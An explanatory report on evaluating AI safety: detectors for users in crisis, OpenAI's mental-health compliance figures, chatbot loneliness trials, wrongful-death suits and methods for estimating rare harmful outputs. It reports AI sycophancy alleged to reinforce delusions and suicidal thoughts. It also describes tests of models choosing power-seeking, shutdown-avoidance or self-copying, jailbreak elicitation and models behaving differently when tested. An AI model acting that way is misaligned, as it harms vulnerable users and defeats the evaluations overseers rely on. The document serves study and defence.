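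A developer can make the detector stricter, but then it misses more people. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that a detector finds. If a stricter setting raises specificity to 99.95% and lowers recall to 80%, the detector flags 560 real cases and about 500 others. Precision rises to 53%, but the detector misses 140 people instead of 7. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to get useful recall.

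The right threshold for flagging a conversation depends on what happens after the flag. If the chatbot only answers more gently and mentions a helpline, a false flag does little harm, so high recall is worth the extra false flags. If the company alerts a parent or the police, a false flag can do real damage, so these alerts should have a separate threshold.

Recall is also harder to check than precision. Clinicians can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged conversations and counting the real cases. To estimate recall, they also have to look for missed cases among the users the detector didn't flag, and in the first example only about one in 141,000 of those users is a missed case. If they checked 10,000 unflagged users and found no missed cases, then by the rule of three up to 0.03% of unflagged users could still be missed cases, or about 297 in the million. Recall could then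 be as low as 70%.

### Three measures of better responses

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and reported three kinds of evidence that the model had improved. A response is "compliant" if it meets OpenAI's own written standards for conversations with users in mental distress.

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected hard cases: compliant responses, August and then October version of GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
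| Production traffic: estimated fall in non-compliant responses | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |

The hard cases are more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, scored automatically. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built such tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The August model's 27% therefore describes its performance on selected hard cases, not across all users who showed signs of psychosis. The rise to 92% shows that OpenAI fixed most of the faults it already knew about. It is weaker evidence about other faults, because a test built from an old model's failures may include few of the new model's own. OpenAI also used the same written guides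 to teach the model and to track its performance, so a mistake in the guides would not lower the score.

The measured improvement depends heavily on the choice of test cases. Failures fell by 61% on the self-harm test in the table, but by 47% and 44% on the addendum's two other self-harm tests of the same two models.

The estimate from production traffic is closer to what users experience, but OpenAI published only the relative change, not the starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that non-compliant responses went from 20% to 7% of the relevant conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%. The estimate also covers only conversations that OpenAI's detector can find. If the detector and the chatbot miss the same subtle signs, the worst failures may be absent from both the earlier and later figures. For self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to both the new model and additional safeguards, so the figure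 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones, which added human judgement to the company's automated grading. Their 39% figure uses GPT-4o as the baseline, while the 65% figure uses the later August version of GPT-5, so the first does not correct the second.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. If half of all responses were undesirable, two people labelling at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is well above chance but far from consensus. Random rating errors tend to make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose half of GPT-4o's responses were truly undesirable and each clinician made independent mistakes on 15% of responses, which would produce agreement of about 74%. An observed 39% fall in undesirable responses would then correspond to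 a true fall of about 56%. This calculation assumes that each response has a right rating. Where clinicians disagree because the profession itself is divided, more careful rating won't resolve the disagreement.

All three measures cover only the model's response. If ChatGPT gives a user a crisis line number, OpenAI can score the response as compliant without knowing whether the user called, closed the app or felt worse.

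### Studies that follow the users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

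On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues could not attribute either change to the chatbot, because every group used one and the season may have contributed. The differences between groups were also small. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than freely chosen topics did.

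People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This result sounds the most alarming, but it is also the least certain because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Loneliness may have led them to use it more, even though the analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality instead. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, made five versions of an open-weight model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation. The warmer versions increased several measures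 of attachment, including sadness at parting, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

Neither experiment had a group that went without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did, comparing three weeks of Replika, a companion chatbot, with a non-AI control. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a 21-day trial of this kind, in which some of the 183 participants played word games instead, found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. But with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A purpose-built product can also have a different effect from a general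 one. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI tool designed to support well-being, found that loneliness fell faster over a semester among students who had the tool than among controls.

In a trial from November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general psychological well-being.

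An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The evidence for this effect is decent but not conclusive. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues weighted their data to account for this uneven dropout and got similar results. But they recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

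In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer, but without random assignment. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who stayed more engaged with their chatbots reported lower well-being, and less time with other people accounted for most of the statistical link. Unhappiness may instead have led people to keep using the chatbot and avoid company. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and people in serious trouble may have been less likely to answer it.

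These studies suggest that chatbot use can have small average effects on loneliness and social life, depending on the product and the user. They cannot measure the crises that worried OpenAI. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a trial of 981 people would include an average of 0.7 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Researchers would need about 112,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in that rate, assuming perfect detection. With the hypothetical 99% detector, they would need about 1.4 million in each group.

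Only a large developer can run a trial of that size. It could give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else, so that nobody is permanently denied it. The trial would still measure only what people type, unless some agreed to answer surveys or share medical records.

### When an early measure can stand in for a later outcome

A developer that cannot wait a year for well-being data has to rely on an early proxy, which medical researchers call a surrogate. For example, doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes. A change that improves the surrogate must also improve the later outcome by roughly the amount the surrogate predicts, so a correlation between the two is not enough.

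This fails when the change also affects the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to respond more warmly to distress. The compliance score, which is the surrogate, rises, and the better responses reduce users' distress by 3 points on some scale. But users also like the warmth, so they spend more time with the chatbot and less with their friends, which raises their distress by 4 points over the following months. Users end up 1 point more distressed despite the higher compliance score.

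Kirk and colleagues saw part of this pattern. In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. For 23% of participants, this sadness rose over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. First impressions were therefore a poor surrogate for later approval, and neither predicted a benefit to health. Two weeks after the trial, Zhao and colleagues found effects on people's sense of competence and autonomy that had not been significant when it ended.

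The best way to test a surrogate is to compare the early figure with the later outcome across several past product changes for which the developer measured both. If changes that raised compliance scores reliably left users better off six months later, the developer has some reason to trust the score for similar changes. One success is not enough, because many measures would match the outcome once by luck. A surrogate that worked for changes to individual responses may also fail for a change that affects how long people talk.

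OpenAI's compliance score has a plausible causal link to outcomes for users in acute crisis, since telling a suicidal person where to get help could matter that night. The score is a weaker surrogate for emotional dependence, which builds up over many conversations that may each look harmless.

### Carrying a warning into later conversations

Looking at one conversation at a time can also miss acute danger. A user might say on Monday that they want to die, then on Thursday ask an ordinary-looking question that is dangerous only in light of the earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it in later conversations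 only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to take better account of earlier warning signs within a single conversation.

In internal tests on difficult simulated cases, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

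These figures again have no baseline. If "improved by 50%" is a relative change, the old rate of safe responses was at most 67%, because the new rate cannot exceed 100%. But OpenAI had already reported over 95% reliability in October 2025, on a set of long conversations that it had also chosen for difficulty. The May tests must therefore have been harder or scored differently, so readers cannot infer a trend from the two results.

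In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter because an inaccurate summary affects several conversations instead of one. Because crises are rare, a system that looks for them among hundreds of millions of people can easily write more summaries about people who are not in crisis than about people who are. OpenAI also found no meaningful user preference between ordinary responses written with and without summaries, but this comparison measures everyday quality, and its average would barely change if ChatGPT mistakenly treated a few users as suicidal.

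The change addresses a gap left by per-conversation tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and the May results suggest that such tests can find faults that don't appear in single messages. The announcement includes no results from production traffic.

### Lawsuits as a source of feedback

Some of the most detailed accounts of harm have reached OpenAI through the courts. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. They claimed that ChatGPT had become their son's "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations but did not. OpenAI published a post on helping people in crisis the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The company introduced parental controls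 in September, and in October it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. The timing suggests that the suit or its publicity sped up this work, but OpenAI was already working on it and might have made the same changes anyway.

Courts decide cases much more slowly than developers release models. On 3 February 2026, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that Judge Stephen Murphy had granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and had paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the shared issue as whether GPT-4o is a defective product. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten days after the MLex report, and will have replaced it several times by the time the court rules on its design.

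The plaintiffs in the consolidated ChatGPT product liability cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate testing and gave it a "sycophantic design" that reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' motion, which covered eight of the cases, five of them concerning the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. One complaint, according to Tech Justice Law, accuses OpenAI of a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and learning from what happens. On that view, learning this way is itself part of the wrong, because users suffer the harms that the company learns from.

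OpenAI disputes the legal basis of the claims. In the coordinated cases, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A court that agreed might not apply product liability law. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgement, saying that the cases involve many factors that the first filings often leave out.

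Prior illness and other troubles make causation difficult to prove. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate claims that he would not have done so without his "relationship" with ChatGPT, which allegedly told him that his mother was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the same complaint mentions a divorce and a struggle with alcohol. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue alongside a state case over the mother's death, without deciding what caused either death.

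The litigation grew during 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints from two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. Florida had already sued in June. Four came from individuals or families in San Francisco, and Tech Justice Law expects these to join the coordinated proceeding. One of the four concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, whose family alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* still presented it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

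Lawsuits are also a highly selective sample. A case reaches court only if someone suffers grave harm, a relative finds the conversations, and a lawyer thinks the claim is worth bringing. Lawsuits therefore omit people whom ChatGPT talked out of suicide and people who died without leaving an account that others could read. Comparing a dozen coordinated suits with the estimated 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning can't show whether the rate of harm is high or low. A rise in filings may reflect publicity as much as a change in the model.

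A lawsuit can provide detail that no compliance score includes. A complaint may draw on months of conversations and on what a family saw at home, and court procedure can force a company to hand over internal documents. A developer can turn such an account into new test conversations within weeks, without waiting for a ruling or conceding that it caused the death. If it waits for the courts to decide causation, it may never get an answer. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the coordination order does not address the merits, and that an earlier case against Character.AI's developer settled before the court reached them.

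## Estimating rare failures from small tests

A developer learns about a failure from a lawsuit only after the failure has hurt someone. Developers would rather know before release how often a failure will occur, but by the rule of three, they would need about three million tests without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand tests. To do so, they need more information from each test than whether the model failed.

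### The elicitation probability of a query

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same query differently each time. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries and refuses the rest of the time. A tester who collects one answer will almost certainly record a refusal, and cannot tell from it whether the model would always refuse.

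In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed measuring this difference. They define the elicitation probability of a query x, written p(x), as the chance that a sampled answer to x shows the behaviour in question. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour consists of one particular sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each of the sentence's tokens. This takes a single run and works however small p(x) is.

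Questions with a small chance of drawing a harmful answer seem to be common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

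Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to describe the risk from a set of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, which matters if an attacker can find the best prompt and reuse it:

worst-query risk = max(p(x₁), …, p(xₙ))

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold τ, such as 50%:

behaviour frequency = P(p(x) > τ)

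The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query carries little risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

A test with 1,000 queries shows roughly how bad the worst query in 1,000 is. It probably doesn't contain anything as bad as the worst query in 100,000, so Jones and colleagues estimate how bad that query would be from how quickly the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows.

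They first convert each elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability always gives a higher score. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63, 10⁻⁴ has −2.22, and 0.5 has 0.37.

The reason for this scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, and maxima similarly tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the survival probability, meaning the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores its logarithm falls along a straight line:

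log S(ψ) = aψ + b

To find a and b, they take the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score has a survival probability of about 1 in 1,000, the next about 2 in 1,000, and so on. They plot the logarithms of these survival probabilities against the scores, fit a line by least squares, and extend it beyond the data. The forecast for the top score among n queries is the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so

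ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting that score back gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to ψ, and therefore shrinks −log p by the same fraction. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log p has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

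| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the top query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The developer in this example has seen no query that works more than once in 10,000 attempts. It can still forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will work about once in 60 attempts.

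Jones and colleagues use the same line to estimate the other two measures. It passes 1% at about 51,000 queries, so roughly one query in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%. To estimate the aggregate risk, they simulate n queries and put the queries' elicitation probabilities into the formula. They take most of these probabilities from the test and the highest ones from the line.

Extrapolation magnifies errors in the test. If the top query in 1,000 happened to have a probability of about a third of 10⁻⁴ or three times 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% or 6.4%, respectively, instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem only partly, because all ten come from the same small test.

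### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely two Claude models and their base models were to answer with one specific piece of harmful information. They then used the results from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

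They compared their forecasts with those from a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so mostly reflects typical queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Tail extrapolation | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
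| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extrapolation clearly beats the baseline and underestimates less than half as often. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

The forecasts are still rough. When Jones and colleagues went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their detailed results for worst-query risk put this share at 72%. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since forecast and outcome differed by less than two percentage points on average. Such misses still matter when a model receives a billion queries,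 because a failure forecast at one in a billion would happen about 1,000 times instead of once if its true rate were one in a million.

A model can word harmful help in many ways, so one fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for it. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment. They sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

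The researchers also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in estimating how often the behaviours occurred was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. However, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do with real tools.

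The most practical test used the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget on attack prompts. Testers could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a more expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

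### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by counting harmful answers takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a different model that fails much more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

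Suppose an altered, less safe version of the model gives each harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original, so that it fails on 20% of attempts. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Each of these counts as only 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimate for the original model is

(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 1/10,000

In general, the weight of an answer y is p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered one. With k samples, the estimate is

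(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where h(y) is 1 if the grader labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by activation steering. They compare a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the difference to its activity while it writes. This lets them estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Their estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples per question.

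This check is weak for the rarest failures. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴, then 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which direct sampling found no failures, so the comparison provides little evidence about probabilities much below 10⁻⁴.

Importance sampling can also give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model fails on one in 10,000 attempts, with 20% of its failures of type A and 80% of type B. The altered model produces A on 20% of attempts but B on only 0.01%. In about 95% of batches of 500 attempts, B never appears and the estimate is about a fifth of the true rate. In the other 5%, B usually appears once, and its large weight raises the estimate to about 16 times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many batches,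 but a developer who runs only one will almost certainly get an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found errors of this kind in practice. They studied versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, given extra training to write secure code. For one programming task, the trained model's true failure rate was about 1.2 in 10,000. The altered model never produced any of the programs behind the observed failures, and importance sampling gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low.

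The paper's own method, ALE, compares the model's token probabilities before and after the security training, then shifts them in the opposite direction to the training until insecure code becomes common. It measures the failure rate there and how quickly the logarithm of that rate changes with the size of the shift. It then extends a straight line from that point back to the safer model to estimate the safer model's failure rate. On the same task, the estimate was 31% too high.

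Across 41 targets, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, including for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each batch needed only 1,024 labelled outputs. But when the altered model reproduced nearly all the real kinds of failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and ALE once overestimated by a factor of five. A developer can't know beforehand how many of those kinds the altered model will reproduce. ALE gives both estimates from the same batch, and a large gap between them is a useful warning, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

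### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model writes a very long answer. The developer tries 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers, and makes small changes to these to create 1,000 new prompts whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of those 100. The developer then keeps the tenth with the longest answers and repeats the process. If it takes six rounds to reach the length of concern, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, after a few thousand tests.

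Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models wrote excessively long or repetitive answers. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internal workings, so they could include commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, and real users don't write that way. They call the probabilities "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer could use them to compare two models, but not to predict how many users will be affected.

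*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. It estimates how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Older methods that search through possible inputs often found no example and so estimated the probability as zero. The new method largely avoids this problem.

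Parulekar and Liu checked their estimates against counts from about 4.3 billion random inputs. That many inputs yield only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. The models had between one and four layers, far fewer than commercial systems, and they do not claim that their results would apply to those systems.

Splitting requires a measure that rises gradually as the model gets closer to failure. Answer length works well, but a database deletion by an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) either happens or doesn't, so it can't serve as a gradual measure. Activation steering has a related problem because it requires examples of the failure to find the right direction.

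In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems by retraining a copy of the model to fail more often. The training uses a proxy for failure that they can calculate even when no failure occurs. If the failure is an agent gaining special permissions and then deleting important data, the proxy could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, so that it fails in ways the original might. They then sample from the copy and use importance sampling to correct the results for the difference between the two models.

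Yang and colleagues tested this method on more than 300 events, most of which were a chosen token appearing somewhere in a short text. They could calculate the true rates of these events very precisely because a model gives the token a probability at every step, even when it chooses another one. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples from a retrained copy of GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, were usually enough to estimate the rate within a factor of about 16. For events with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with retraining included.

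This is the strongest check of any method at such low rates, but it covers only small models and artificial events. Yang and colleagues also warn that their diagnostics can look good even when the copy has missed an important way of failing, because the samples give no sign that it is missing from them.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

To find out which of these methods works best, researchers need to measure each method's error, but ordinary measures work poorly when the true probability is close to zero. If an event has a probability of one in a million and a method estimates zero, the squared error is only 10⁻¹², which looks excellent, but the error on a logarithmic scale is infinite.

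Dividing the error by the true probability before squaring it is only a limited improvement, because it penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates. Yang and colleagues point out that the penalty is at most 1 for an underestimate, but 81 for a tenfold overestimate and 9,801 for a hundredfold overestimate. A method that always returned zero would therefore score better than one that occasionally guessed high. Yang and colleagues instead report how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the true probability in 95% of repeated runs.

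Parulekar and Liu designed a score that lets the user decide how much worse underestimates are. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. The loss is rescaled so that a tenfold error produces about the same loss whether the event's probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. If ε is negligible, a tenfold error in either direction produces a loss of about 2.96 when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the loss is 1.40 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.70 for a tenfold underestimate.

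This is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A rule without this property can reward forecasters for exaggerating.

The choice of α changed which method did best. With α at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat its strongest rival on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With α at 2, the rival did better because it tended to overestimate, which protected it from the heavier penalty for underestimates. A developer should therefore decide how bad each kind of error would be before comparing methods, or it may be tempted to choose the penalty that gives the answer it wants.

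### Where the assumptions fail

All of these estimates depend on which queries the developer tests. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the same generator produced the test queries and the larger query sets. They suggest taking test queries from past traffic or a small beta test, but these may not match later use, because attackers change their prompts when a model refuses and users find new uses for a new model. A model that detects a test may also have lower elicitation probabilities there than in real use, which would make the forecast too low.

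Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing out harmful answers. For one question, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Estimates from a random 30% of the reworded questions predicted the worst cases among the rest well. But both groups contained versions of the same questions, and predicting the response to an entirely new kind of question would be harder.

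Extrapolation also requires a regular tail, in which the worst queries are more extreme versions of those just below them. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, and works half the time. A random test of 1,000 real queries has a 2% chance of including one. If the test missed the jailbreak, the developer in the earlier example would forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 queries, when the true figure would probably be at least 50%. Even though the test queries came from real use, their ten highest scores would contain no information about the jailbreak.

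Developers can partly check for this by using 1,000 queries to forecast the result for 10,000, then running all 10,000. A failed forecast would show that the line can't be trusted, while a successful one would support it only over that range. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean forecasting six orders of magnitude beyond it.

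The grader has to be extremely reliable too. When failures are rare, most of the failures it flags may be false positives, as with the flags for users in crisis, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The most convincing checks in this research used failures that a computer can identify almost perfectly, such as an insecure line of code or the presence of a token. Psychological harm is much harder to label, and even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI often disagreed.

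Finally, a single output has to be able to show the harm. This assumption is reasonable when the harm comes from weapon-making instructions or a command that destroys data, but it fails for emotional dependence, which builds up over many conversations. If no single answer counts as a failure, every elicitation probability is zero, and so is the aggregate risk. The same problem arises when someone splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations.

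Researchers could treat a whole conversation as one output. Angell and colleagues outline how to do this with a simulated user, but the estimate would be informative only if the simulated user responded realistically to the model. Importance sampling would also become less stable, because a conversation's weight is the product of the weights of its parts, so small differences compound. Even a perfect simulation would not show what happens in the user's life outside the conversation.

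A developer also has to identify a failure before estimating its rate. None of these methods would have stopped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI was not testing its release candidates for flattery.

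## OpenAI's forecasts of model misbehaviour, checked after release

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which starts from real users' messages and includes a search for failures that nobody has listed. Researchers also use it before a model's release to record how often they expect each kind of misbehaviour, and after the release they count how often it happened.

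*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company was checking its own forecasts with its own data.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
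2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and run it on the replies. The share it flags is the forecast for real use.
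5. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a student asked GPT-5.2 for help with four physics problems. The simulation might delete GPT-5.2's answer to the fourth and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. The simulation ends with that answer, so it doesn't show how the student would have reacted. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

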